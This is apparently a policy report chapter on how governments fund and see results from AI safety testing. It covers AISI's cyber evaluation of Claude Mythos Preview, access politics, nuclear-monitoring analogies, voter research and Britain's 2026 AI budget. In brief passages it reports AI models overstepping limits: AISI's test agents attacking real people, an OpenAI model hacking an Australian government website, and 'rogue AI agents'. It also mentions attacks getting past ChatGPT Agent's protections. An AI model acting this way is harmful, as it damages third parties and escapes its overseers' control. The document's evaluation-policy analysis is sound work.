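### One evaluation from budget to use

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are an example of how a funder can lose track of the work. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave only selected partners access, because it believed the model's ability to find security flaws could lead to large-scale cyberattacks.

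The British science ministry pays for AISI's testing, and no foreign government appears to share the cost. If Canada had agreed to pay a tenth of it, Canadian officials would know the budget and probably the general plan of work, but the payment would not entitle them to see the evaluation. Anthropic gave AISI access to the model under an arrangement between the two, and paying AISI would not have made Canada part of it. Anthropic and Britain would decide whether Canadians could even watch the tests.

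*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran. In the first, the model had to find and exploit weaknesses in target systems to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. The second used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

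The model failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI also couldn't say whether the model's success meant it could break into a well-defended system, because the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

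It is not publicly known who read the full results. Anthropic presumably saw findings about its own model, and the NCSC, which works closely with AISI, probably did too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Narayan said the institute had already acted on its findings, but the article doesn't describe the action. A foreign co-funder would have had no automatic right to read the full results.

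The imagined Canadian funder would see the work again when AISI published a summary, less than a week after Anthropic's announcement. The summary gives success rates, numbers of attempts, computing budgets and limitations. It doesn't include transcripts of the attacks, which would be the best evidence of whether AISI had tested the model well but would also help an attacker most.

The last step is what the developer changed in response to the evaluation, which outsiders usually can't see. AISI's summary doesn't mention any change that Anthropic made. Occasionally a company does report one. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a third-party summary of an OpenAI post, the American institute CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attack that used them got past the agent's protections about half the time, and OpenAI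 fixed them within one business day. A funder would like to see a flaw, a repair and a date every time. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra is more typical. It lists stronger protections and mentions external testing, but doesn't match any protection to a tester's finding.

More publication would help, though perhaps less than expected. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a much harder range with three separate zones and automated defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. AISI's technical report was unusually detailed, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises it. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI also disclosed weaknesses in its test. It had switched off one of Windows' main protections because of a technical conflict, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting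 position than intended.

Even with all this information, a funder could reasonably disagree with AISI about whether the money was well spent. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A funder could see the result as a test that can no longer separate the best models from each other, or as an early warning, to which the NCSC responded by telling British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The same published facts could therefore support a cut or an increase. In its post for the Network, France's institute recommends that evaluators first establish what decision the work will inform, and for whom. A funder that had this in writing beforehand could judge the result against it.

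Partners see much more when they do the testing together. In July 2025 the Network reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. The exercise was meant to improve methods, and the institutes that took part know how the tests worked because they helped run them. This avoids most of the problems of confidentiality and attribution, but work that ten governments can share freely is unlikely to include the most sensitive results.

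Britain and the United States went further in July 2026, when their institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model trailed the leading American closed models on cyber abilities. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, within days. Any government with enough computers and skilled staff could then repeat the tests, which is usually impossible for the models that worry governments most.

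### Which governments could test restricted models

As of April 2026, Anthropic appears to have given Mythos Preview only to the American and British governments and about 50 mostly American companies and organisations, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Access was uneven within the American government. TNW's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency had the model while the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses.

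According to The Decoder, officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe spoke to Politico that month. Only the German agency said it was in talks with Anthropic about the model, which it had not been able to test. These governments could read AISI's public summary as soon as it came out, but they could not check its findings on a question they considered urgent for their own security.

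In early June, Anthropic extended the programme to groups from more than 15 countries, Malay Mail (2026) reported. Australia's government was among them. On 12 June, the American government barred foreigners, including foreign employees of American companies, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union lost access it had been offered only days before. TNW's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early users kept the older preview. Washington lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them.

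In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AISI, reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI wrote in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model at that point. The White House was later reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October, Narayan announced that Britain would again test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy.

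| Government | Documented access in 2026 | Documented gaps |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mythos Preview from the start; Mythos 5 for selected agencies | Some agencies had only briefings on Mythos Preview |
| United Kingdom | Mythos Preview in April; Mythos 5 by August; the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, in October | Mythos 5.1 before its September release |
| Australia | Mythos Preview from June | Mythos Preview before June; Mythos 5.1 at release |
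| European Union | Its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September | Lost an offer of access in June; Mythos 5.1 at release |
| Germany | Talks about Mythos Preview | No test of Mythos Preview by mid-April; Mythos 5.1 at release |
| Canada | None documented | Mythos 5.1 at release |

Nothing suggests that payments for shared research determined who got access. Anthropic chose the first recipients, and the American government later overruled it. Canada helped found the Alignment Project but has no documented access to any of these models. Australia gained access through an expansion that favoured organisations whose software many others depend on. A government that joins a shared fund hoping to see restricted models may be disappointed, because the fund's managers can't promise access that a company controls and Washington can withdraw.

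This also makes AISI a riskier investment for its partners. After the Mythos 5.1 episode, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That judgement now looks too strong, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and regained wider access within weeks. But Narayan declined to promise that the arrangement would last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A partner might pay for three years of testing and get access to the important models in only one of those years.

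### Britain and Canada

Some partners can see more through private channels. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI partnership first announced in May 2024. In the text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, they promise to work on common security standards and hold regular exchanges about frontier capabilities and test methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They plan to share information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

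The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. Four of them belong to the International Network, whose other six members, including France and Japan, are outside the alliance. Those six may well get sensitive findings in other ways, and Britain has separate AI agreements with some European governments, including a joint statement with Germany from June 2026. But equal membership of the Network doesn't guarantee equal information, so if all ten members paid into a common fund for testing, some would probably learn much more than others about the testing they had paid for.

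The text of the renewed partnership doesn't mention money or specify what the sensitive reports will contain, how often they will come, or whether Canada will receive results about individual models. The partnership handles dangerous information more easily than confidential information, because intelligence channels can safely carry an account of an attack method, but Britain may still need a developer's permission to pass on what it learned from an unreleased model.

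Secret reports also go to people who don't set the budget or defend it in public. A cleared security official in Ottawa might read one and conclude that the testing is excellent. But the finance official who decides on the next payment may not have clearance, and a minister couldn't quote the report in parliament. The people who defend the spending in public would have hardly any more to say, even though others in the Canadian government would know more about the work's value.

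### Nuclear inspectors and test-ban monitors

For decades, governments have funded two nuclear bodies in Vienna that share very different amounts of information with their members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions.

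The IAEA's standard agreement with the countries it inspects, dating from the early 1970s, requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. Each year the agency publishes its conclusions, mostly for groups of countries, and gives member governments a more detailed, confidential report. Its governing board also receives special reports on difficult cases, such as Iran. For most countries, members learn that inspectors found no sign of nuclear material being diverted, but they see little of the evidence. The absence of a secret bomb programme is a credence good, much like the absence of an AI catastrophe.

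The CTBTO's main product is data. Its monitoring system has more than 300 stations and laboratories, which detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Every country that has signed the treaty can receive both the raw data and the organisation's analysis, so its own scientists can check the analysis against the data. The system detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Tsunami warning centres also use the data, so members benefit from the stations even in years without a nuclear test.

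Both bodies rely mainly on assessed contributions, and both have survived. The IAEA's members held its regular budget roughly flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, even though the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 had exposed serious gaps in safeguards. They then agreed to an increase, largely for safeguards, and voluntary contributions, especially from the United States, have covered some of the remaining needs. The CTBTO's annual budget is around $130 million and has also grown little in real terms for long periods. Members have kept funding it even though the treaty has never come into force, because several countries whose ratification is required, including the United States, have not ratified it. The United States has still been the largest contributor for most of the organisation's history. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped paying for preparations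 for on-site inspections but continued to support the monitoring system.

This American choice is probably the best evidence here that visible results help sustain funding. The government had turned against the treaty but kept paying for the part that sent it data every day. However, the data were also useful to American intelligence, and on-site inspections could one day have taken place on American territory, so visibility may not have been the reason.

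The overall comparison is weaker still. The IAEA shows its members much less than the CTBTO does, yet it has kept a far larger budget. It has advantages unrelated to visibility, including a widely shared fear of nuclear weapons and programmes in medicine and farming that give poorer members other reasons to belong. The CTBTO costs most countries little, many of them host its stations, and much of the expense of building its system is in the past. Assessed contributions may explain the survival of both bodies better than anything they show their funders. Both organisations also lasted, so comparing them can't show how many others failed because their members saw too little.

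AI testing could copy the CTBTO only in part. Seismic data can expose a nuclear test without helping anyone to build a bomb, so the organisation can safely send the same records to every signatory. The transcript of a successful AI cyberattack is harder to share safely because it also shows how to carry out the attack. For open-weight models such as Kimi K3, partners can at least repeat each other's tests. For restricted models, they mostly have to trust the testers' conclusions, as the IAEA's members do with its inspectors. Unlike AI testing, though, the IAEA's inspectors have a legal right of entry and its members owe dues every year.

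## How voters and legislatures treat spending on prevention

Even assessed dues come out of national budgets, and the politicians who set those budgets want to be re-elected. Spending helps them if citizens notice a benefit, connect it to something the government did, and credit the politician responsible. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold called such effects traceable in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). David Mayhew had argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that American legislators put much of their effort into claiming credit. They prefer benefits for a particular place or group, because one legislator among hundreds can plausibly take credit for a bridge but not for the state of the economy.

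Voters can't easily trace the benefits of shared AI safety research to their own government. They can't see an attack that never happened, and most have probably never heard of the Alignment Project. Even if one of its methods became famous, a minister from one of the smaller contributors could hardly claim credit.

Nobody seems to have measured whether voters reward spending on shared AI safety research, and the sums are probably too small to affect an election. The closest large-scale test comes from natural disasters in the United States, where the same government pays both to limit damage beforehand and to help people afterwards.

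### Disaster spending and American elections

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied about 3,100 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief was mostly direct payments, such as those to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood defences, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes. They estimated how each type of spending affected the vote for the president's party, controlling for disaster damage and the party's previous result. The method mainly compares each county with itself over time and removes nationwide swings, so the result can't be explained by the fact that some counties often flood or always vote the same way alone.

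Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Healy and Malhotra could reject the hypothesis that both types of spending had the same effect, so imprecise data can't fully explain the difference.

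They also estimated that an extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 over all future cycles, assuming an interest rate of 4% a year and that the defences lost 6% of their value each year. Other researchers often cite the $15, but it is a rough figure. The standard error of the underlying estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone. Even at the bottom of that range, the spending more than paid for itself. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the best of the rejected projects might have achieved less. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

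Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Forgetfulness doesn't fit, because spending in the final year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years. Confusion about which president had paid is also unlikely, because voters gave no reward for projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Larger projects did no better than small ones. Who received the money did matter, as voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not collective relief, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention that paid them directly. A grant for AI safety research pays only a few researchers directly.

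### What voters want and what they notice

Later surveys suggest that voters favour disaster prevention over relief, contrary to Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that they "seem interested only in the cure". For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked 2,932 Americans in 2021 which of the two the government should put first. Prevention was the choice of 69%, including majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government, while 20% chose relief. Support held up fairly well against counterarguments. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement with prioritising prevention was 0.80 among people who read only arguments for it and 0.72 among those who also read the case for relief. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent in the news, again found strong support.

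Survey answers don't commit respondents to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention. These passed about as often as other measures. This is good evidence that people mean what they tell pollsters, although a ballot measure puts the proposal directly to voters, which an ordinary election does not.

Both sets of findings can be right. Survey respondents learn what prevention is and may learn what a particular governor spent on it. Outside the survey, relief follows a disaster that has been in the news for days, while few people hear about a reinforced levee. Voters may therefore value prevention but fail to reward it because they don't know it happened. If so, better publicity could help AI safety funding more than trying to change people's values.

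But voters also have to believe that the spending works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, ran an experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods occur almost every year. People chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament whose preparedness efforts, relief efforts and results varied at random. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but when they knew that preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Over six rounds, people who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed seemed more willing to reward the effort itself, though Hartmann treats this result as only suggestive.

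Funders of AI safety often can't tell whether a programme worked, so a minister may get credit only for trying. This is discouraging because the Malawian voters gave less credit for that.

Distrust could make voters even less willing to reward prevention. Hartmann describes a theoretical model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) in which voters withhold rewards because a corrupt politician could profit from spending on a danger that isn't real. The evidence is mixed. Hartmann found no sign that fear of corruption drove the results in Malawi, and the Americans whom Gilens and colleagues surveyed didn't consider misuse of funds an especially good reason to prefer relief. But UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports a laboratory experiment in which trust fell when participants knew that leaders could personally benefit. A voter who knows that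 OpenAI helps pay for research on the safety of its own products might have similar doubts.

Evidence that preparedness works increases support for it, but only modestly. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government does. Some participants first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million given by participants who had not read this. That increase is small given the size of the claimed savings, and no comparable figure exists for AI safety. People who had lived through disasters were no more supportive of preparedness than others.

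Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed American state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. But according to the summary by Gilens and colleagues, legislators gave more weight to public support for relief and believed that their constituents cared more about it. A finance minister who wrongly assumes that nobody cares about AI testing could cut it even though no voters had asked for the cut.

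### Paying into international funds

Domestic flood defences protect the people who pay for them, but voters asked to support an international fund also have to consider foreign governments. Experiments on climate funding show which features of a fund matter to people.

*Determinants of Public Support for International Climate Finance in Donor Countries* (Gampfer, Bernauer and Kachi, 2014) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people judge proposals whose features vary at random so that researchers can isolate the effect of each feature. The experiment had 1,500 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Germany, according to Good Authority's *What type of climate change funding for developing countries*. Support for climate funding was higher when other donor countries paid a large share, when donors and recipients made decisions jointly, when the money went to efficient governments,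 and when it funded both emissions cuts and adaptation to climate change. Support did not differ significantly with how poor or badly affected the recipient country was.

The finding about other donors conflicts with the simplest model of a public good, in which a country pays less when others pay more. Voters may care about fairness, or they may think that a small fund is pointless. Other work, including a study by Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014), however, suggests that support for costly climate policies depends little on what other countries do. If voters do care about fair shares, they will find them hard to judge in the Alignment Project, because the public record doesn't show how much most of the governments paid.

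The finding about joint decisions is also hard to apply to AI. The experiment concerned donors and recipients, whereas the Alignment Project's funders are mostly rich countries and companies, and AISI runs the selection. Canadian or Australian voters might favor a board on which each government had a vote for similar reasons, but nobody has tested this.

People support prevention less when it costs more. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage and randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. People were less likely to back the more expensive versions. Still, many people support expensive international schemes. *Attitudes toward global policies* (2023), a survey of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain, found majority support for a climate scheme that would fund a worldwide basic income. Majorities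 were also willing to sign a real petition. A list experiment, which lets people hide their individual answers, found no sign that they were giving the answer they thought respectable instead of their real view.

Shared AI safety research costs little per person. Canada's $1 million for the Alignment Project, for example, is less than three cents per Canadian. The cost is therefore unlikely to turn voters against it, but very few people will notice if the funding stops.

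### Transparency without results

A government that can't show results can still be open about how it spends money. Heinzel, Reinsberg and Swedlund (2024), in *Transparency and citizen support for public agencies*, tested how this openness affects support for foreign aid, which is unpopular in Britain and produces most of its benefits where voters can't see them. Their sample was 2,058 British people, weighted to represent the population.

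In the first of three experiments, one group rated their support for aid given through the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Another group first read that the ministry's website names the people in charge and shows where each project's money goes. Average support was 4.95 out of 10 in the first group and 5.54 in the second, about 12% higher. The effect was strongest among people who disliked aid or distrusted the civil service.

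The second experiment compared imaginary agencies that did or didn't publish six types of information. Each type raised support by around 10% of the average, and staff numbers raised it about as much as detailed information on projects. The third experiment compared transparency with six other reforms. Transparency did about as well as fighting corruption or concentrating on the poorest countries, and better than coordinating with other donors. Only a focus on countries that respect human rights did better than transparency.

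The participants in these experiments were told only that information was available. They didn't read it, and they weren't told that the aid had worked. This is encouraging for AI safety, because AISI could publish more about its budget, staff and grants without revealing how to carry out a cyberattack, and so could a joint fund. Donor coordination had little effect on support, which suggests that a fund would need to offer voters more than cooperation.

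The effect may be smaller in practice, because the researchers measured support immediately after people read about the agency's openness, and most citizens never visit such a website. The effect also wasn't statistically significant among people who had voted to stay in the European Union. Heinzel and colleagues also compared 22 European countries and found more public support for increasing aid in those with more open aid agencies. But that is a correlation, and popular agencies may find it easier to be open.

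Aid agencies' disclosures also tend to be harmless, as Heinzel and colleagues point out. An AI testing body, however, may have to admit that its agents attacked real people, as AISI did in August 2026. SDG Communicator's *Navigating the transparency dilemma* (2025) notes that agencies that score well on international transparency indices don't always make information easy for their own citizens to find. AISI's technical reports could have the same weakness, since they are detailed but mostly useful to specialists.

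### Polls and legislatures on AI

Public opinion is clearer on AI safety rules than on AI safety spending. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. There appears to be no published poll from 2025 or 2026 in which people chose between funding AI testing and, say, funding hospitals or lowering taxes. Support for regulation is a poor guide to support for public spending, because companies would bear most of the direct cost of regulation.

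Legislatures have paid the national institutes some attention. In 2024 the science committee of Britain's House of Commons said it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test some companies' models before release. In December 2023 leaders of the US House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research through the new American institute. They worried that NIST was choosing recipients without enough openness or competition. Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years for a national institute in its 2024 budget, but Parliament does not seem to have held a separate inquiry into the institute's work.

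Both interventions concerned procedure. A committee can find out whether AISI had access to a model or whether NIST advertised a grant, but it can't easily judge whether the testing made anyone safer. Legislators who mostly see procedural problems may become unsympathetic to a body that is doing good work. But their questions can also help such a body do its job, as when a committee demands better access for AISI.

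### Britain's October 2026 budget

The £120 million increase for AISI is the largest recent test of how a government treats this spending. It was part of a package of about £600 million that the Chancellor, John Healey, announced on 24 October 2026, four days before his Budget. The table lists the main items from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Recipient or programme | Purpose | Sum |
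|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats; £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165 million |
| AISI | Testing, research and technical standards | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | AI-based cyber defence | £60 million |
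| Sovereign AI Fund | Investment in British AI companies | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI's procurement scheme | Research contracts in health, AI security and other fields | £60 million |
| Regional partnerships | Local use of AI | £30 million |
| AI Economics Institute | Research on jobs, growth and productivity | £23 million |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | Training and research links | £18 million |
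| AI Challenge Prize | AI tools for everyday problems | £15 million |

AISI's share was about a fifth of the total and less than £2 per British resident. The Treasury didn't say how many years the money would cover. Spread over three years, it would raise AISI's budget of roughly £66 million a year by about 60%. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, which at face value is more than the government's whole biosecurity contribution.

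The funding came after months of alarming news. The Straits Times linked the package to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and to an OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Then, on 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

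The PHP flaws came too late to explain much of a package announced two days later, because treasuries negotiate budgets over months and the government had to arrange the biosecurity lab's credits and partnerships beforehand. The summer's incidents were early enough to influence the package, and the most direct evidence that they did is a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Professional Security (2026) lists the unit among the Budget's measures, but the Treasury's list of 24 October and CNA's itemised report do not include it. Ministers may have added it late in response to events, or they may have held back the announcement until Budget day.

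The incidents' effect on AISI's £120 million is harder to establish. AISI already had a large budget before any of them. AI models were also becoming much better at cyberattacks, which would have strengthened the case for testing even without an accident. Anthropic had just released a major model without giving it to AISI first, so ministers had a reason to show that they still took the institute seriously. The Treasury's stated reasons were security, economic growth and less dependence on other countries. Those reasons also cover chip design and investment in British companies, so much of the package looks like industrial policy.

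Treasury plans from before July would show how much the incidents changed Britain's spending, but they aren't public. Other countries' decisions may eventually help answer the question. People in Canada and Australia saw the same news, and Australia's government was one of the victims. If neither country increases its spending on AI safety, something particular to Britain probably explains more of its increase than the incidents do.

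AISI's testing accident in August evidently didn't stop ministers from giving it more money. They may have seen the accident as further proof that AI agents are dangerous. The same accident might have counted against an institute with a worse reputation.

A government has good political reasons to act after a frightening event. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied American elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished leaders for severe weather damage but responded much more strongly to what officials did about it. Spending on AI security lets a minister be seen responding to a danger people have just heard about, even though its purpose is to prevent the next incident. For a short time, this spending has some of the political advantages of disaster relief.

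These advantages may not last until the next renewal. Experts had already warned about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. After the storm, California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but the decline is very large for a city that had flooded less than three years earlier.

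The British money went almost entirely to national bodies, for reasons that go beyond electoral advantage. The Treasury can expand an existing institute by changing its own budget. To put £120 million into an international fund, it would first have to agree with other governments on shares, rules and a location, which is difficult in the weeks after a scare. AISI and the NCSC can also handle secret information that ministers might not want to share with every partner. A government that says it wants to depend less on other countries also can't easily present a payment to a foreign-run fund as part of that policy.

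National bodies are also easier to take credit for. Healey can say that his Budget created the AI Biosecurity Lab, and a new cyber centre will bring training and jobs to Manchester. A minister who contributes to shared research has much less to announce, even if the research makes the public safer.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did call the lab "a major new global institution", and other countries will be able to use whatever it and AISI publish. AISI could also spend some of its £120 million on another round of the Alignment Project, but the Treasury's announcement doesn't mention the project.

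## Whether performance reports change what governments pay

AISI's budget increase followed a summer of alarming incidents, but a shared programme can't rely on such incidents happening before every budget. It could instead report on its own performance and hope that funders reward good work. Aid ministries have the most experience with this. Since 2008, several have publicly scored the international bodies they fund, with the aim of moving money towards the best ones.

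### How donors rate international bodies

The Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), based at the OECD in Paris, carries out joint assessments of UN agencies, development banks and global funds for 21 mostly rich countries. Under the method it introduced in 2026, assessors judge each body on 56 core indicators, which cover how it plans, manages risk and achieves results. They read its documents, interview people and run surveys. An assessment typically takes 12 to 15 months.

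The reports are public. Officials in the member ministries also get private briefings, and the governing boards of the assessed bodies discuss the findings. In 2025, for example, the network briefed the board of UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, while the agency was preparing its next four-year plan, according to MOPAN's annual report (2026). The examples of influence in that report are mostly changes in strategy and management. MOPAN's *Our work* also claims an influence on funding decisions.

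Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden have also run their own reviews. In *Assessing International Organizations*, the political scientist Ranjit Lall groups the criteria in all these assessments into six dimensions: results, cost, management of resources, openness, strategy and use of knowledge.

Britain's Multilateral Aid Review of 2011 compared 43 bodies that together received £3.6 billion a year in core funding from the Department for International Development (DFID), then the British aid ministry. No other donor had published such a broad comparison and tied it to funding decisions, according to DFID's *The Multilateral Aid Review* (2012). The reviewers scored each body on how much it contributed to British development objectives and how well it was run, then combined the two scores into a verdict on value for money. DFID's *Taking Forward the Findings of the UK Multilateral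 Aid Review* (2011) lists nine bodies as very good, 16 as good, nine as adequate and nine as poor.

Four of the poor performers lost their core funding: the International Labour Organization (ILO), UN-Habitat, the UN's office for disaster reduction and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). Another four, including UNESCO and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), went into "special measures" and had to improve urgently. The ninth had already merged into UN Women.

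The cuts were tiny. The National Audit Office's *The multilateral aid review* (2012) puts DFID's payments to the four agencies at £8 million in 2010–11, or 0.2% of the core funding under review. At that rate, the payments would total £32 million over four years, but according to DFID, the minister told Parliament that the cuts would free more than £50 million for better agencies. DFID also planned to give most of its new money to the best performers, but the share of core funding going to bodies rated very good or good would rise only from 74% to 77% by 2014–15.

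Auditors blamed part of this on legal commitments. Britain had to pay its share of the European Union's budget whatever the reviewers thought of EU aid, and some UN agencies charge a minimum fee for membership. To stop paying UNIDO's assessed contribution of about €7 million a year, Britain had to give notice and leave the organisation. UNIDO protested that a more thorough review would have given it a better score, and that it already had a policy the reviewers thought it lacked.

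The auditors also found that bodies that set standards had more difficulty scoring well, because the reviewers wanted evidence of effects on people's lives and a standard affects people indirectly, through what others do with it. The ILO, which is best known for its labour standards, was among the four that lost their funding. The International Network's agreed practices for evaluating AI would probably score badly on the same form.

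The review may have changed behaviour more than budgets. Most of the bodies the auditors contacted thought it had increased the pressure to reform. Two years later, DFID found that some of the agencies it had criticised were improving (Betteridge 2013, *'Reasonable progress' at UN agencies*). But the auditors had warned that the agencies and, to a degree, DFID itself had an interest in showing better scores. DFID's *Multilateral Development Review 2016* (2016) covered 38 bodies and claimed to hold them to a higher standard.

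### Lall's study of ratings and funding

Britain's cuts might have led other donors to cut too, or to fill the gap. In *The Financial Consequences of Rating International Institutions*, Lall (2021) studied contributions from all donors to 53 bodies from 2000 to 2016, each rated by MOPAN or at least one of the five governments. He compared each body's income before and after its ratings came out, controlling for stable differences between bodies and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. He then added 30 unrated bodies to check that the results didn't simply reflect a trend among the rated ones.

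On average, ratings had no detectable effect on funding. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the European Development Fund had equally good ratings, but UNHCR's contributions more than doubled while the Fund's income fell by about a fifth. The Commonwealth Secretariat and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) were rated equally badly, but the Secretariat lost a fifth of its income while UNEP's funding grew about as fast as UNHCR's.

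Lall argues that ratings matter only under certain conditions, one of which is competition. If many bodies do similar work, a donor can punish a bad one by moving its money to another. But a donor that cuts the budget of the only body doing the work gets less of something it wants. It then also has little reason to reward good performance, because it couldn't credibly threaten to take the money back.

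The other condition is strong working partnerships with non-state actors such as charities and companies. Partners lobby for a body that scores well. Lall expected them to abandon one that scores badly, partly to protect their own reputations, and officials at the Commonwealth Secretariat told him their partners had done this.

To measure competition, he asked the head of each body how many international institutions did similar work. The answers became a score C, from 0 for none to 4 for more than 20. He built the partnership score A, from 0 to 1, out of the partners listed on each body's website, counting only those with a real part in the work and giving more weight to those involved at several stages. With R for the body's rating, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, his main estimate is:

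effect on the logarithm of contributions = R × (−0.256 + 0.086C + 0.499A)

For a body with average partnerships, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 10% more money if it had five to ten competitors, 20% more if it had ten to twenty, and 30% more if it had over twenty. Among the quarter of bodies with the strongest partnerships, the difference was between 15% and 40%.

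Lall's 172 interviews with donors and agency staff support this explanation. Of the 63 donor officials who knew about the ratings, 54 said the ratings had influenced funding, and about four in five of those said the number of competitors an agency had affected their response. An Italian official asked who would lead the global response to climate change if donors stopped paying for UNEP. An economist at the fund that helps countries stop using ozone-depleting chemicals complained that it had good ratings but got no extra money. He thought this was because donors had no alternative.

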